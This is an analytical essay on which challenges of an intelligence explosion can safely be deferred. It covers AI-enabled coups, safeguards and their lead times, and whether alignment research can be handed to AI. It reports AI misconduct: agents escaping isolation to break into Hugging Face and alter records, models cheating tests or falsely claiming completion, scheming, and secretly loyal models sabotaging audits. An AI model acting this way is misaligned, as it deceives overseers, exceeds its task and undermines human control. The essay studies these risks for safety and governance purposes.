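# Criteria for judging whether a challenge of rapid AI progress can safely wait

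## What it means for a challenge to wait

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI that does AI research speeds up its own improvement, and decades of progress happen within years or months. It is expected to produce superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human at nearly all cognitive work. It would also bring new weapons, new ways to seize power, claims to property in space, and AI systems that might have interests of their own. Each of these would force society to make a consequential decision, and the decisions would come in quick succession. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) call such developments "grand challenges" in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. Nobody can prepare for all of them at once, so some will have to wait until AI, or better-informed people, can take them up. Much of the literature calls this "punting" or "deferring" a challenge,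 and the difficulty is telling which challenges can safely wait.

### Why progress might speed up

The case for expecting an explosion rests mainly on growth rates. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the world's total research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while AI cognitive labour grows more than 500 times as fast as human cognitive labour. This difference has little effect while AI does a trivial share of research, but once AI's share rivals the human share, total effort starts to grow far faster. They conclude that a century's worth of technological progress could then happen in under ten years. Mathematics and computer science would speed up most, because much of the work can be done through reasoning and simulation. Fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments would speed up less, and human deliberation would hardly speed up at all. To show what this would mean for governments,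 they imagine the last century happening ten times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and the bombing of Hiroshima would come three months after the launch of the Manhattan Project.

AI already does some AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in March the company's own agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks, completed 23% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and that by October they completed 46%. OpenAI cautioned, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026), that part of the rise may reflect a change in which tasks researchers choose to delegate. Outside checks are scarce. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, examined the same question at a rival company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration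 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anyone deciding today what can wait has no firm public measure of how close an explosion is, or whether one is coming. MacAskill and Moorhouse think one is more likely than not this century and possible within a decade. They add that we would lose little by doing much of the preparation, even if the explosion never happens, whereas people who wait for certainty will probably get it too late to act.

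### The argument for postponing everything except alignment

Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what their designers intend. Many people who expect superintelligence think alignment is the only problem that needs work in advance, and MacAskill and Moorhouse present the reasoning as an objection to their own paper. Suppose most of the other challenges arise only after someone has built superintelligence. If that superintelligence is catastrophically misaligned, it takes over, and questions about space law or the rights of AI systems no longer matter because humans will not settle them. If it is aligned, people can ask it those questions and get better answers than anyone could produce today. Therefore, in either case, work done now on anything but alignment achieves nothing.

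This reasoning is sound in some cases, as they acknowledge. Their example is drug discovery. Suppose AI will soon find candidate drugs far faster than people can. Spending more today on searching by hand may still matter a good deal to patients who fall ill before the AI arrives, but it will have little effect afterwards, because the AI will find far more candidates than the manual search did. They reach a similar verdict on nanotechnology and on technology for shaping human preferences. Both will probably come late in the explosion, so preparing for them now has limited value, although a few people should still develop expertise in case these technologies affect other challenges.

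As a general rule the argument assumes too much. Alignment has to succeed, but so do several other things. The help has to arrive before the challenge does. Whatever solution the AI recommends has to be still possible at that point. And the people who must decide need to have access to the help and be willing to use it. Any of these can fail while alignment succeeds, and MacAskill and Moorhouse accordingly arrive at a three-part list of what to prepare for now:

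1. Challenges that arise before superintelligence can help with them. Their candidates are takeover, highly destructive technologies, concentration of power, and "epistemic disruption", by which they mean AI's effects on a society's capacity to reason collectively.
2. Challenges for which some window closes before superintelligence can help, even if the challenge itself comes later. Concentration of power appears here as well, together with new competitive pressures, mechanisms that lock in particular values, digital minds (AI systems or emulated brains that might matter morally) and the governance of space.
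3. The help itself: getting useful superintelligence sooner, in a form that key decision-makers can use and do use, and opening it to as many actors as possible without raising other catastrophic risks.

A window is the period in which a given solution to a challenge remains possible. Precedent can close it. For example, governments are setting norms for autonomous weapons now, and those norms could affect how large a drone army states feel free to build later. Windows also close because of lead time, the interval between starting a preparation and having it ready. New treaties and institutions can take years to negotiate, people in high office serve terms of years, and the officials who will make decisions during an intelligence explosion may be unable to learn the background once it is under way. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that superintelligence would necessarily shorten such delays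 by much.

Another kind of opportunity exists only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China could in principle agree today that whichever reaches superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Each has a reason to sign, since a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources is worth more to a state than a 20% chance of all of it. Once one side has won, it no longer has that reason. Philosophers call this kind of ignorance about one's own future position a "veil of ignorance", and even good advice cannot restore it once it is gone.

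Work on making AI help usable in government tends to be mundane. When MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025, British and American civil servants in sensitive posts could not easily use the most powerful publicly available models because of procurement rules and confidentiality concerns. Governments can start to address both now. Officials may also distrust good advice or take only the advice they like. Developers can influence whether an AI adviser flatters a politician or presses them to question a plan. When change is this rapid, getting usable help even a few months earlier could be very valuable.

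A defender of the sceptic's view could say that superintelligent negotiators might do in weeks what takes diplomats years. That would weaken the point about lead times where drafting and bargaining cause the delay. It would matter much less where the delay comes from an electoral calendar or from the time people need to learn and to trust, and it would not help at all once the winner of a race has lost its motive to bargain. The three-part list is also tentative, because it names challenges that "could" belong under each heading and places them by plausible reasoning about an unprecedented period, with only a few historical parallels as support. Even so, the sceptic needs the stronger claim that nothing outside alignment is worth doing early, and a single clear exception is enough to disprove it. Practical project lists have also tended to reject that claim. Forethought's *Project Ideas for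 Making Transformative AI Go Well* (2024), which deliberately leaves alignment aside, says that most of its projects would be valuable even if everyone knew that AI would turn out aligned.

### Decisions, preparations and research

The claim that a challenge can wait is ambiguous, because it could refer to the decision, the preparation or the research. The decision might be about who may own what, which beings have which rights, or which technologies to ban. The preparation is whatever has to be in place for people to make the decision well or carry it out, such as a treaty, an agency, trained staff or physical equipment. The research is the work of finding out what a good decision would be.

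Research, preparation and decisions respond differently to the arrival of capable AI. Research consists mostly of thinking, which AI seems most likely to make abundant. Preparation often also requires construction, consent or practice, which more thinking does not always speed up. A commenter on *Which questions can’t we punt?*, a 2026 essay that proposes postponing many questions about the later stages of the AI transition, observes that strategy research is about as purely cognitive as work gets, but that other kinds of preparation may face inherent delays, so postponing them looks risky if later phases move fast. A decision can wait as long as the options stay open, which depends on what other people do in the meantime.

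Whether space governance can wait depends on which part of it is in question. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an international agreement that nobody will send probes to settle other star systems, at least for the time being or without widespread approval. This would postpone the decision about how to govern settlement until superintelligence can help people think it through, and much of the research into the best arrangement can wait too. The agreement itself has to be negotiated earlier, because it would be of little use once probes are on their way.

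Postponing a decision is also different from ignoring it, as the example shows. If a single launch can settle the matter, the decision stays open only while everyone able to launch holds off, and getting them to do so takes work.

### Importance and urgency

A challenge is important to the extent that much depends on how it turns out. It is urgent, or time-sensitive, to the extent that work done now achieves something that the same work done later could not. Either can occur without the other, though people easily confuse them because high stakes seem to demand immediate attention. Nanotechnology might prove as consequential as anything on MacAskill and Moorhouse's list, but they would leave most of the preparation for later. Rules on which software a ministry may buy matter little in most years, but if they would keep ministers from using AI advice in the few months when it counts most,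 someone needs to change them well beforehand.

*Which questions can’t we punt?* recommends that researchers postpone some questions that "ultimately seem more important" than the ones they take up. This is not a contradiction, because high stakes make early work more valuable if it changes the outcome, but they aren't evidence that it will. Later researchers with better tools may reach the same result in far less time. It is also a mistake to choose a question only because time to work on it is running out. If the question hardly matters, it is sensible to let the deadline pass.

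### Five tests of urgency

Five tests help to judge whether a challenge is time-sensitive. None of them measures importance, which needs a separate estimate.

1. *Can people undo the choice later, at a cost they could bear?* If they cannot, and if they stand to learn things that might change their minds, then keeping the choice open has what economists call option value, a gain one can in principle calculate. The challenge is time-sensitive when someone may make the irreversible choice before that learning has happened.
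2. *Does whoever acts first gain an advantage that later actors cannot overcome?* A yes marks the challenge as time-sensitive, because rules that arrive after the first move have to constrain a party that has grown strong enough to resist them. The name for this process is first-mover entrenchment.
3. *Does the challenge arrive, or its window close, before trustworthy AI help does?* Help is trustworthy in the relevant sense if it is competent at the task, honest, checkable, and available to the people who must decide. If any of these is missing when the moment comes, people will have to rely on work they did earlier.
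4. *How much work will the problem have received by the time anyone needs the results?* "Very little" points towards starting now. The amount of work to date, which is what people usually mean by neglectedness, can mislead here, since a problem that nobody studies today may get a flood of attention from AI researchers in good time.
5. *Once a decision exists, how much effort, time and consent does it take to change it?* A high reopening cost makes the period before the decision unusually valuable. This differs from strict irreversibility: a legislature may have full power to repeal a law and still never assemble the votes.

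Manual drug screening looks postponable by nearly all of these tests. A compound that nobody screens this year can still be screened next year. A patent on an early find lasts for a limited term and does not stop others from looking for different drugs. The example assumes that competent AI help is close and will do far more work on the problem than people could do by hand in the meantime. A laboratory that postpones manual screening can resume it as soon as it has the staff and the money. However, the delay harms patients who need a drug before the AI can find it, and the more doubt there is about when that will be, the stronger the case for continuing to search by hand.

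## Seizing power with AI: does the danger come before the help?

The arrival test asks whether a challenge comes before trustworthy AI help does. Seizure of power is a natural case for it, because a country in which a few people have used AI to take over the government may be unable to turn to AI for help while those people control it. By contrast, a laboratory that puts off screening compounds by hand still has the compounds when better AI arrives. People tend to apply the test by asking only whether the challenge or the help comes first, which leaves out the time that preparations take.

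### The arrival test as an inequality

Count time in years from today. Let *C* be the date when the challenge arrives, *H* the date when trustworthy help becomes available, and *L* the lead time. People who wait for the help before they start preparing will be ready at *H* + *L*. Waiting fails if

*H* + *L* > *C*,

and the latest safe date to start is *C* − *L*.

Suppose the challenge comes in year 4, the help arrives in year 3, and the preparation takes 2 years. Work has to start by year 2, before the help exists. Preparation that starts when the help arrives will finish in year 5, a year too late, even though the help arrives a year before the challenge.

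The three quantities are easy to get wrong. Lead time covers only the delay that better thinking can't remove. If most of the two years went on drafting that AI could do in a week, and only nine months on debate and hiring, waiting until year 3 would be safe. The date of the help is when the people who need it can use it. A company may have an excellent AI adviser running on its own computers long before any judge can consult it. The date of the challenge is the last moment when the preparation would still work, which can be well before anyone sees the damage. A rule against tampering with military software has to be in force when the tampering happens, even if nobody exploits the flaw for years.

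Nobody knows these dates, so a planner has to treat each as a probability distribution. Suppose the challenge is equally likely to come in year 4, 6 or 8, and the help in year 3 or 5, independently of each other. The lead time is still 2 years. Waiting then fails half the time, although a planner who used only the average dates, year 6 for the challenge and year 4 for the help, would expect to be ready just in time. If the help comes in year 3, the preparation is ready in year 5, too late for one of the three possible challenge dates. If the help comes in year 5, the preparation is ready in year 7, too late for two of them.

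The two dates are unlikely to be independent, because the same progress in AI drives both, so the gap between them is what matters. If the help always came two years before the challenge, a two-year preparation could wait for it, however uncertain the calendar dates were. But fast progress shrinks the gap. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that progress could speed up tenfold within about a year and a half of AI taking over all AI research. They base this on limited data and assume that no other bottleneck emerges. If they are right, help that is two years ahead of the challenge at today's pace would be only about ten weeks ahead at the new one, while a legislature that needs two years to pass a law would still need most of that time.

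An early start makes a difference only if *C* falls between *L* and *H* + *L*. If the challenge comes before then, even preparation that starts today won't be finished in time. If it comes later, people could wait for the help and still be ready. Starting now is worthwhile if the probability that *C* falls in this range, multiplied by the loss that preparation would prevent, exceeds the extra cost of doing the work early. For example, a 10% chance of preventing a loss of 100 units justifies spending up to 10 units. Because a large enough loss can justify almost any expense, it is as important to examine whether the preparation would work as it is to examine the dates.

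### Why this danger may come early

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* briefly argues that human attempts to seize power will come before AI can help deal with them. An AI system that tries to take over a country by itself has to obtain money, access and obedience while people try to stop it. A head of government or the chief executive of a large AI company already has some of each. AI only has to supply what such a person lacks, so an intermediate level of capability might be enough. If they succeed, any later superintelligence will belong to them, and nobody else can ask it to restore the balance of power.

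The first half of this argument is hard to dispute, because any system that could seize a country alone could presumably also do so with powerful people on its side, if it were willing to cooperate with them. But this only shows that a human takeover becomes possible no later than an AI takeover. The arrival test compares when the danger arrives with when the help does, and AI of intermediate capability might help a court or a rival party as much as it helps a usurper.

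Unequal access to AI is the deciding factor. Chan and colleagues point out that developers use the most capable research systems internally first, and that a company could automate much of its research without outsiders noticing. Insiders may therefore have powerful AI months before the people whose job is to check them. The help can be available to those seizing power but not to everyone else. In that case *H* is later than *C*, and the test fails even for a preparation that needs no lead time. A successful seizure could postpone *H* indefinitely for everyone outside the group.

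There are also reasons to expect the danger to come later. *Extreme power concentration* (Hadshar, 2025) acknowledges that powerful people will fight to keep their power and that coups almost never happen in mature democracies. AI that makes a coup easy in a fragile state may be far from enough in a state with strong courts, a professional army and several competing AI companies. The usurpers would also have to trust their AI, even though most of the people who could supervise it for them would oppose the coup. An early date is therefore plausible but not established.

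The available forecasts do not settle the question. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations that AI will automate months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. Hadshar cites AI researchers who give even odds that AI will be able to automate all human tasks by 2047. These forecasts cover different things, and neither is about a coup. A planner who takes both seriously has to allow for a challenge arriving anywhere from two to twenty years from now, and a safeguard that takes years to put in place could be too late if the challenge arrives early.

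### How a small group could take control

Large undertakings have always needed many people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, and Hadshar notes that running Amazon takes 1.5 million. Anyone who wants to do something on that scale has to persuade a workforce that it is at least tolerable. Would-be dictators depend on people too, and are restrained by them, since soldiers can refuse orders and officials can resign or talk to the press. AI could remove that restraint by doing these people's work.

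This matters most directly in the military. Hadshar describes several ways one person or a small group could gain control of enough military AI for a coup. A government might train its systems to obey a particular official instead of the law. Someone at an AI company might give a system a secret loyalty, so that it behaves properly under inspection but serves that person's ends. Later systems built with its help might carry the same loyalty into the government and the army. An attacker with a large advantage in hacking might also take over many systems at once. A usurper might not need most of a country's forces, because a few battalions have been enough for some past coups when the rest of the army chose not to intervene.

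Exclusive access to advanced AI could also strengthen more traditional ways of seizing power. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a report on AI-enabled coups by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, who expect such access to help with political strategy, propaganda and finding weak points in constitutional safeguards. The same work warns of "snap coups", in which whoever controls a superintelligent system overturns the existing political or military authority. On this view, a state that wins a race to superintelligence may not remain stable, because its own officials and engineers, or an outsider who has planted a hidden means of control, could use the system to take power.

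The leaders of an AI developer could first gain control of the company itself. As AI replaces staff, fewer people remain who would know what the leaders are doing or could object to it. The leaders could then use the company's systems to gain influence over the state, for instance by persuading a few key decision-makers. Chan and colleagues list this kind of persuasion among the uses of privileged or secret access.

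A small group could also gain control without a coup. In a scenario invented by Hadshar, an American company automates AI research in 2029, and the government responds by merging the country's AI projects under a classified council. The company gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers. Six years later, its executives and those of a second company control most of what anyone hears about the council's work, and they no longer need to seize power. Citizens have AI advisers too, but most are weaker versions of the two companies' own models, and when people ask about a merger of those companies, the advisers give answers that favour it. The scenario is not evidence of how likely this outcome is, but it shows how the arrival test can mislead when it treats a challenge as a single event. The opportunities to object disappear one at a time, so it would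 be hard to say in which year the challenge arrived.

There is little evidence about these mechanisms. The closest case in Chan and colleagues' paper is a 2026 incident involving roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to complete security tests in isolation. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to alter the records of what they had done. This is some evidence that a large AI workforce can act together in ways its supervisors do not notice in time. It also suggests that a usurper could not count on such a workforce to obey, because the agents went beyond the task their operators had given them.

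### Safeguards and how long they take

One safeguard is for AI models to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately. Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* proposes that developers write this into model specifications, the documents that set out how a model should behave. Blatant cases are easy to specify. But a president might give an order that may conflict with the constitution, and someone has to decide beforehand how confident the AI must be that it does before refusing. MacAskill and Moorhouse raise this example in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* and leave the question open. Developers can train a refusal into their next model fairly quickly, but an army will want to know exactly when its systems would disobey, and agreement on that could take much longer.

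A model's refusals are no use if somebody has secretly trained it to make an exception. Forethought therefore wants an independent organisation to audit AI systems for sabotage and hidden goals. The organisation would also test whether a secretly loyal model could sabotage the audit, which becomes a real possibility once AI does much of the auditing. Good internal security at AI companies would make secretly training models this way harder. Both measures look quite tractable to Hadshar, unlike the underlying economic pressure to replace human workers.

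Outsiders also need to know how much of its research a company has automated. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring standard reports on this and on how companies supervise the AI that does the research. They find that existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover companies' internal use of AI or don't specify what companies must report. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing in advance on a trigger, such as AI automating half the work of machine learning researchers, because people may never agree that something serious is happening if AI improves in modest steps. They also suggest spreading data centres and the semiconductor supply chain across democratic countries, so that no single government or company could easily cut the others off. Building on that scale takes a long time, however well it is planned.

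The influence of technical staff is the safeguard with the clearest deadline. Companies currently need their machine learning researchers and would struggle to replace them. Forethought proposes a coalition whose members would refuse to work for any company or government project that crossed certain red lines, or that would not let outsiders verify that its AI refuses blatant power grabs. The members will lose much or most of their leverage once AI has automated their work. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that AI did 1% of the company's research and development on its own, with only broad human supervision, in March 2026, and 26% by August. Anthropic measured this itself, and the remaining work may be harder to automate. Still, if researchers wait to organise until AI can advise them, they may have little leverage left.

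Hadshar warns that people in authority could simply remove a safeguard when it becomes inconvenient. Any measure that depends on the goodwill of one company or ministry has this serious weakness, which is a reason to prefer arrangements that require several independent parties to agree to the removal, and to make them soon. The veil of ignorance that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe between rival states also exists within a country. Almost all Americans might agree today that no tiny group should be able to take complete control of the government, but those who come to expect such power will resist limits on it.

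### Can coups that need much stronger AI wait?

Some strategy researchers who want to postpone questions about later stages of the AI transition think near-term coups, and the concentration of power more generally, may deserve work now. They see much less reason to work directly on coups that only very strong AI would make possible, because they expect that by then weaker AI will have multiplied the world's capacity for strategic research and researchers will know far more about the systems and institutions involved. They make an exception for building coalitions to guard against the later coups, and for finding out whether early decisions will set precedents.

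This is largely right for research. A detailed plan drawn up today for parliamentary oversight of a superintelligent army would rest on guesses about the army and the AI, so whoever had to use it would probably start again. Work on near-term coups will also produce much of what later work needs, since audits, reporting rules and refusals are useful against both near-term and later coups.

The case for delaying preparation is weaker. It depends on people having time between the two kinds of coup to learn from the first and prepare for the second, and an intelligence explosion could reduce that time to weeks. The later coup could also begin well before anyone seizes power. If someone gives an early system a secret loyalty and that system helps build its successors, the time to prevent a coup with very strong AI is while AI is still fairly weak. The multiplied research capacity also helps only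 if people who want to prevent the coup have access to it. An AI company with exclusive access to the best systems could have ample strategic advice while its overseers had very little.

A better approach would divide the work by kind. Designing institutions for a world with superintelligence can mostly wait, but safeguards cannot wait if they take years to install or depend on people who are about to lose their influence, even if the coup they are meant to prevent is further off.

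### Making the help arrive sooner and reach more people

Work today can change the date when AI help arrives, which this section has so far treated as fixed. Forethought estimates that a dedicated effort could make AI good at "macrostrategy", meaning big-picture reasoning about strategy and philosophy, three to six months sooner. Developers may otherwise get to this skill late, because there are few good examples to train on and it is hard to tell a right answer from a merely agreeable one. Forethought wants people with good judgement to produce examples and tests, engineers to build software that gets better strategic work out of existing models, and research managers to learn in advance how to use new models. It would also secure computing power and priority access to future models, and be willing to spend well over $100 million on running them. The estimate of three to six months is a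 guess, and there is no track record to check it against.

In the earlier example, with the challenge in year 4 and a lead time of 2 years, help that came six months sooner would still be too late, because the preparation would be ready halfway through year 5 instead of at the end. If the lead time were fifteen months, the same six months would mean the preparation was ready three months before the challenge instead of three months after. Earlier help is therefore most useful for preparations that would otherwise be slightly late, and the slowest ones still need an early start.

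Earlier help may also bring an earlier challenge. An AI system that gives excellent strategic advice to a parliament could also give it to a conspirator, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect advanced AI to offer each user better strategic expertise than a team of elite human strategists. If help and the challenge both come six months earlier, the gap between them stays the same and everyone has six months less to prepare. Work to bring help sooner therefore has to favour defenders, for instance by concentrating on AI that audits other AI or checks official claims. MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider starting the intelligence explosion sooner so that it unfolds more slowly. If developers use up the easy software improvements now, there is less room for a sudden jump later and more time to benefit from good AI advice before the hardest decisions. This widens the gap between *H* and *C*, but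 it also leaves less calendar time before the explosion begins, which is worse overall for any safeguard with a long lead time.

Wider access looks more promising here because it addresses the main reason help fails to arrive. If courts, opposition parties and journalists have AI about as good as the government's, no one gains an advantage from exclusive access. Competition may partly bring this about without special effort. Hadshar mentions that AI progress may come to depend less on expensive training runs and more on computing power at the time of use, which could let more companies compete at the frontier. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that neither concentrated nor widespread access is automatically safe, since powerful capabilities are harder to monitor when many people have them. MacAskill and Moorhouse would therefore withhold particular knowledge, such as how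 to design bioweapons.

Access also has to be independent. The citizens in Hadshar's scenario could consult AI freely, but this didn't help them because the companies they needed advice about had built it. A legislature that wants help overseeing an AI company should be able to get it from that company's competitors, under contracts that neither the company nor the government can cancel at short notice. An independent supplier doesn't guarantee that the advice is competent or honest. Arranging contracts and security clearances also takes time, though probably much less than setting up a new agency or agreeing a treaty.

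### What the other tests add

Whether a seizure of power could be reversed depends on how far it goes. People have overthrown many usurpers, usually because the regime still needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers. A group that had automated its army and drew its revenue from AI would need them much less. Hadshar expects AI-enabled concentration of power to reinforce itself for similar reasons, and the harm could last a very long time. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain why the available means of correction would fail. The explanation is convincing for a group that controls the army, the economy and most of the information in the leading AI power. It is much less convincing for a group that has captured a single company, or a state whose rivals have comparable AI. Hadshar stresses that controlling one institution may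 be a long way from controlling everything important.

The answer is similar for first-mover entrenchment. A developer whose AI improves itself might turn a lead of a few months into one that nobody can close, and Chan and colleagues think a state might do the same with a modest military lead. But if self-improvement stalls or the technology spreads quickly, competitors catch up.

AI-driven concentration of power is a neglected problem. Hadshar knew of a few dozen people working on it in 2025, few of them full-time, whereas 80,000 Hours' *How to make a difference* estimates that around 1,000 work on AI alignment and control. Many more people in governments, universities and civil society work on the concentration of power in general, and some of them may turn to AI as the danger becomes obvious. Almost everyone has an interest in preventing a takeover, including most of the people who are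 powerful now. But this attention may come too late to help, and AI researchers cannot make up the shortfall if they work for the usurpers. The field is also so small that its sources overlap. Davidson worked on both the coup report and Chan and colleagues' paper, and Hadshar on both the coup report and the profile, so agreement among these sources is weaker evidence than agreement among independent groups would be. Hadshar advises most people only to bear the risk in mind for now, because badly executed plans could backfire.

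How easy a decision should be to reopen depends on whether it limits power or grants it. A safeguard against a coup should be hard to undo, since the people it restrains will be the first to want it gone, while a grant of power should be easy to end. Governments often take emergency powers in a crisis, and AI would let them use those powers for surveillance and control at a speed and scale they have never had. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) recommends that emergency AI systems shut down automatically on a set date, and that independent boards be able to revoke permission for them earlier. With a fixed end date, the government has to win a vote to keep the system, instead of its opponents having to win one to end it.

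## Handing alignment research to AI: can the help be trusted?

A legislature that doubts one company's AI can consult a competitor's, but this option helps alignment researchers much less because they doubt AI systems in general. They want a system to do what its designers intend, even when nobody is watching and when it is more capable than its supervisors. This is hard because developers shape a system through examples and rewards, and a system can do well on those while learning to pursue a different goal.

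Some people who hope to postpone other challenges until AI can help would also leave most alignment research to AI. This looks circular. Before relying on a system's alignment research, people need reason to believe that the system is trying to help and that its conclusions are sound, and much of alignment research is about how to establish this. So people cannot leave all of alignment to AI, though they may not have to solve the whole problem first. How much they have to solve depends on the job they give the AI, since a system that runs experiments under a researcher's supervision doesn't need to be nearly as trustworthy as one that decides whether its successor is safe to release.

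### Four things that trust requires

Competence, honesty, checkability and uptake by those who decide can each fail while the other three hold.

An incompetent system might report its results honestly, in terms any expert can follow, to managers eager to act on them, and still never solve the problem. This is the least dangerous failure because everyone can see that the problem remains unsolved. The main loss is the time people spent waiting.

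An honest system makes a real effort and reports truthfully what it did and found. Systems can fail to do this without any long-term plan to deceive. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, cites the developers' own figures. On impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. A more serious possibility is scheming, in which a system covertly and strategically pursues an objective of its own. Even if good reviewers caught every error in the work such a system submitted, they couldn't review better work that it had withheld.

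People may be unable to check an AI system's work even when the system is honest and capable. It might produce a correct argument that no human can follow or distinguish from a similar argument with a mistake in it. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) describes a hypothetical large team of average online workers trying to evaluate new research in string theory. Dividing the task into small pieces, or letting the workers listen to AI systems debate it, would probably not help them enough.

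Uptake, meaning whether people act on the AI's advice, is the least technical of the four. If a company's AI correctly concludes that the next model is unsafe, that helps only if managers delay the release. They may go ahead anyway because a competitor is about to launch, or because a second AI adviser gives an answer they prefer.

Honesty and checkability can partly substitute for each other. People can use a result they can test thoroughly even if they doubt the system that produced it, but otherwise they have to rely on what they know about the system. Competence and uptake have no comparable substitute. In another of Carlsmith's examples, a detective believes an alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because the suspect seems unlikely to be able to invent it. The same alibi from a superintelligence would be much weaker evidence.

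### Starting with AI that is as good as human experts

Carlsmith argues that people should aim first for AI that can safely do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He calls this an "alignment MVP", a term he takes from the alignment researcher Jan Leike, who adapted it from the business term "minimum viable product". Building it can be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, and Carlsmith thinks it is probably much easier. Many copies, working quickly, could then take on the rest of the problem while humans continued to review the research as it appeared and stepped in when they saw something wrong.

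He wants this mainly because safety work will fall behind if AI speeds up the work of making systems more capable while a small number of people do the safety work by hand. The arrival test applies here too, with a dangerously capable system as the challenge.

Whether the plan can work depends on how well people can evaluate the research, which varies a great deal. Some alignment work has a numerical target, such as reducing how often a model flatters its users. Other work resembles ordinary experimental science. For example, researchers have trained models to write insecure code and found that the models became misaligned in other ways too. Reviewers may disagree about what such a result means, but they can often settle the question with another experiment. Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly good record of judging science like this.

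He is more worried about what he calls conceptual research, which people can judge only by thinking and arguing about it, such as working out which dangers a safety plan has to cover or whether a collection of experiments really shows that a system is safe. The label depends on how people evaluate the work, not how abstract it is. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it doesn't count because physicists could check the mathematics and test the predictions. Philosophical questions, which people often suggest postponing, do count, and philosophers have disagreed about many of them for centuries.

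Carlsmith's answer to the circularity depends on this difference. He is cautiously optimistic that people can build an alignment MVP mostly through experimental work, without major conceptual advances that nobody can test. He compares this to building an AI physicist, which wouldn't necessarily require its builders to do much physics. Automated experimental research could then improve the methods for judging conceptual work. For instance, researchers could withhold recent string theory results from an AI system's training data and see whether physicists from other fields can use the system to reach them. If they can, there is some reason to trust the same method of checking on questions nobody has answered yet.

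How much reason this gives is disputed. Bowkis and colleagues note that if people can't evaluate the hard task, they can't directly measure whether success on the easier one carries over to it. Carlsmith accepts that known answers are scarcer in fields like philosophy, and that the argument for trusting the first alignment MVP will itself be partly conceptual, because it requires combining many kinds of evidence into one judgement of risk. People have to make that judgement without an AI they already trust to do the research, so some circularity remains, though less than there first seemed to be.

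Commercial incentives may help, because companies also want reliable AI for biology and product design, where evaluating the work raises some of the same problems. But an AI that cheats or flatters in capabilities research wastes a training run, while the same fault in an argument that a system is safe could lead to catastrophe. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of Carlsmith's essay argues that capabilities research may be easier to automate, because developers can measure its success by things like revenue, while alignment depends on fallible human judgement. If that is right, even a large effort to automate alignment research would leave some risk that the help comes too late.

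Scheming would make all of this harder. In 2025 Carlsmith thought it very unlikely that that year's models were scheming. He also thought it plausible that the first systems able to do expert-level alignment research would not be scheming, particularly if they came soon and resembled those models. If they were scheming, he would look for a different plan before trying to get research out of them. OpenAI's agents have since tried to alter records of their own actions in the Hugging Face incident. This makes it harder to assume that AI systems are honest, though it doesn't show that those agents had a hidden long-term objective.

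### Known failures: AI researchers do well

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested AI agents on the kind of alignment research that is easiest to check. It covered ten failures that benchmarks can already measure, including deception, flattery, and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read a survey of earlier research, propose a training method, apply it to a small open-weight model for about half an hour, and get back a score. Agents could see one another's results. They were not allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model or train on benchmark data.

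The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

The baseline is the model's score before the new training, and the optimum is a perfect score of 1, so a method that raises a score from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of the fraction of the gap closed across three to five benchmarks. If a method closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, the ordinary average is 0.33 but the geometric mean is 0, so agents had to improve on every benchmark to score above 0. Chen and colleagues also disqualified methods that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

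For all ten failures, the leading method improved the model on another benchmark the agents never saw. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for more testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In almost every case, these methods reduced the failure in open-ended conversations with an automated auditing tool called Petri. These extra tests matter because a method can raise a score without changing the behaviour it is supposed to measure. When agents worked to improve only one benchmark, the gains did not carry over.

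Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers, with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, to propose methods for seven of the failures. Each had up to eight hours. The agents searched for an average of 6.4 hours, and their best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures. Starting the agents from a human idea made no clear difference. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favors the agents. The humans could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so was probably partly due to luck.

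A smaller trial came closer to a real handover. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, its best attempt scored 65% on a Petri audit covering all ten failures, against 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. However, Sonnet was trying to raise this score, and the early version had already received some alignment training.

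The agents were mostly honest, but Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to get a higher score by luck, and none of the methods the paper reports came from cheating. The true rate could be higher, because Opus 4.8 did the research, approved the code and confirmed suspected cases of cheating, so the reviewer may have had the same blind spots as the researcher. Chen and Kirchner are also both affiliated with Anthropic, whose models did the work.

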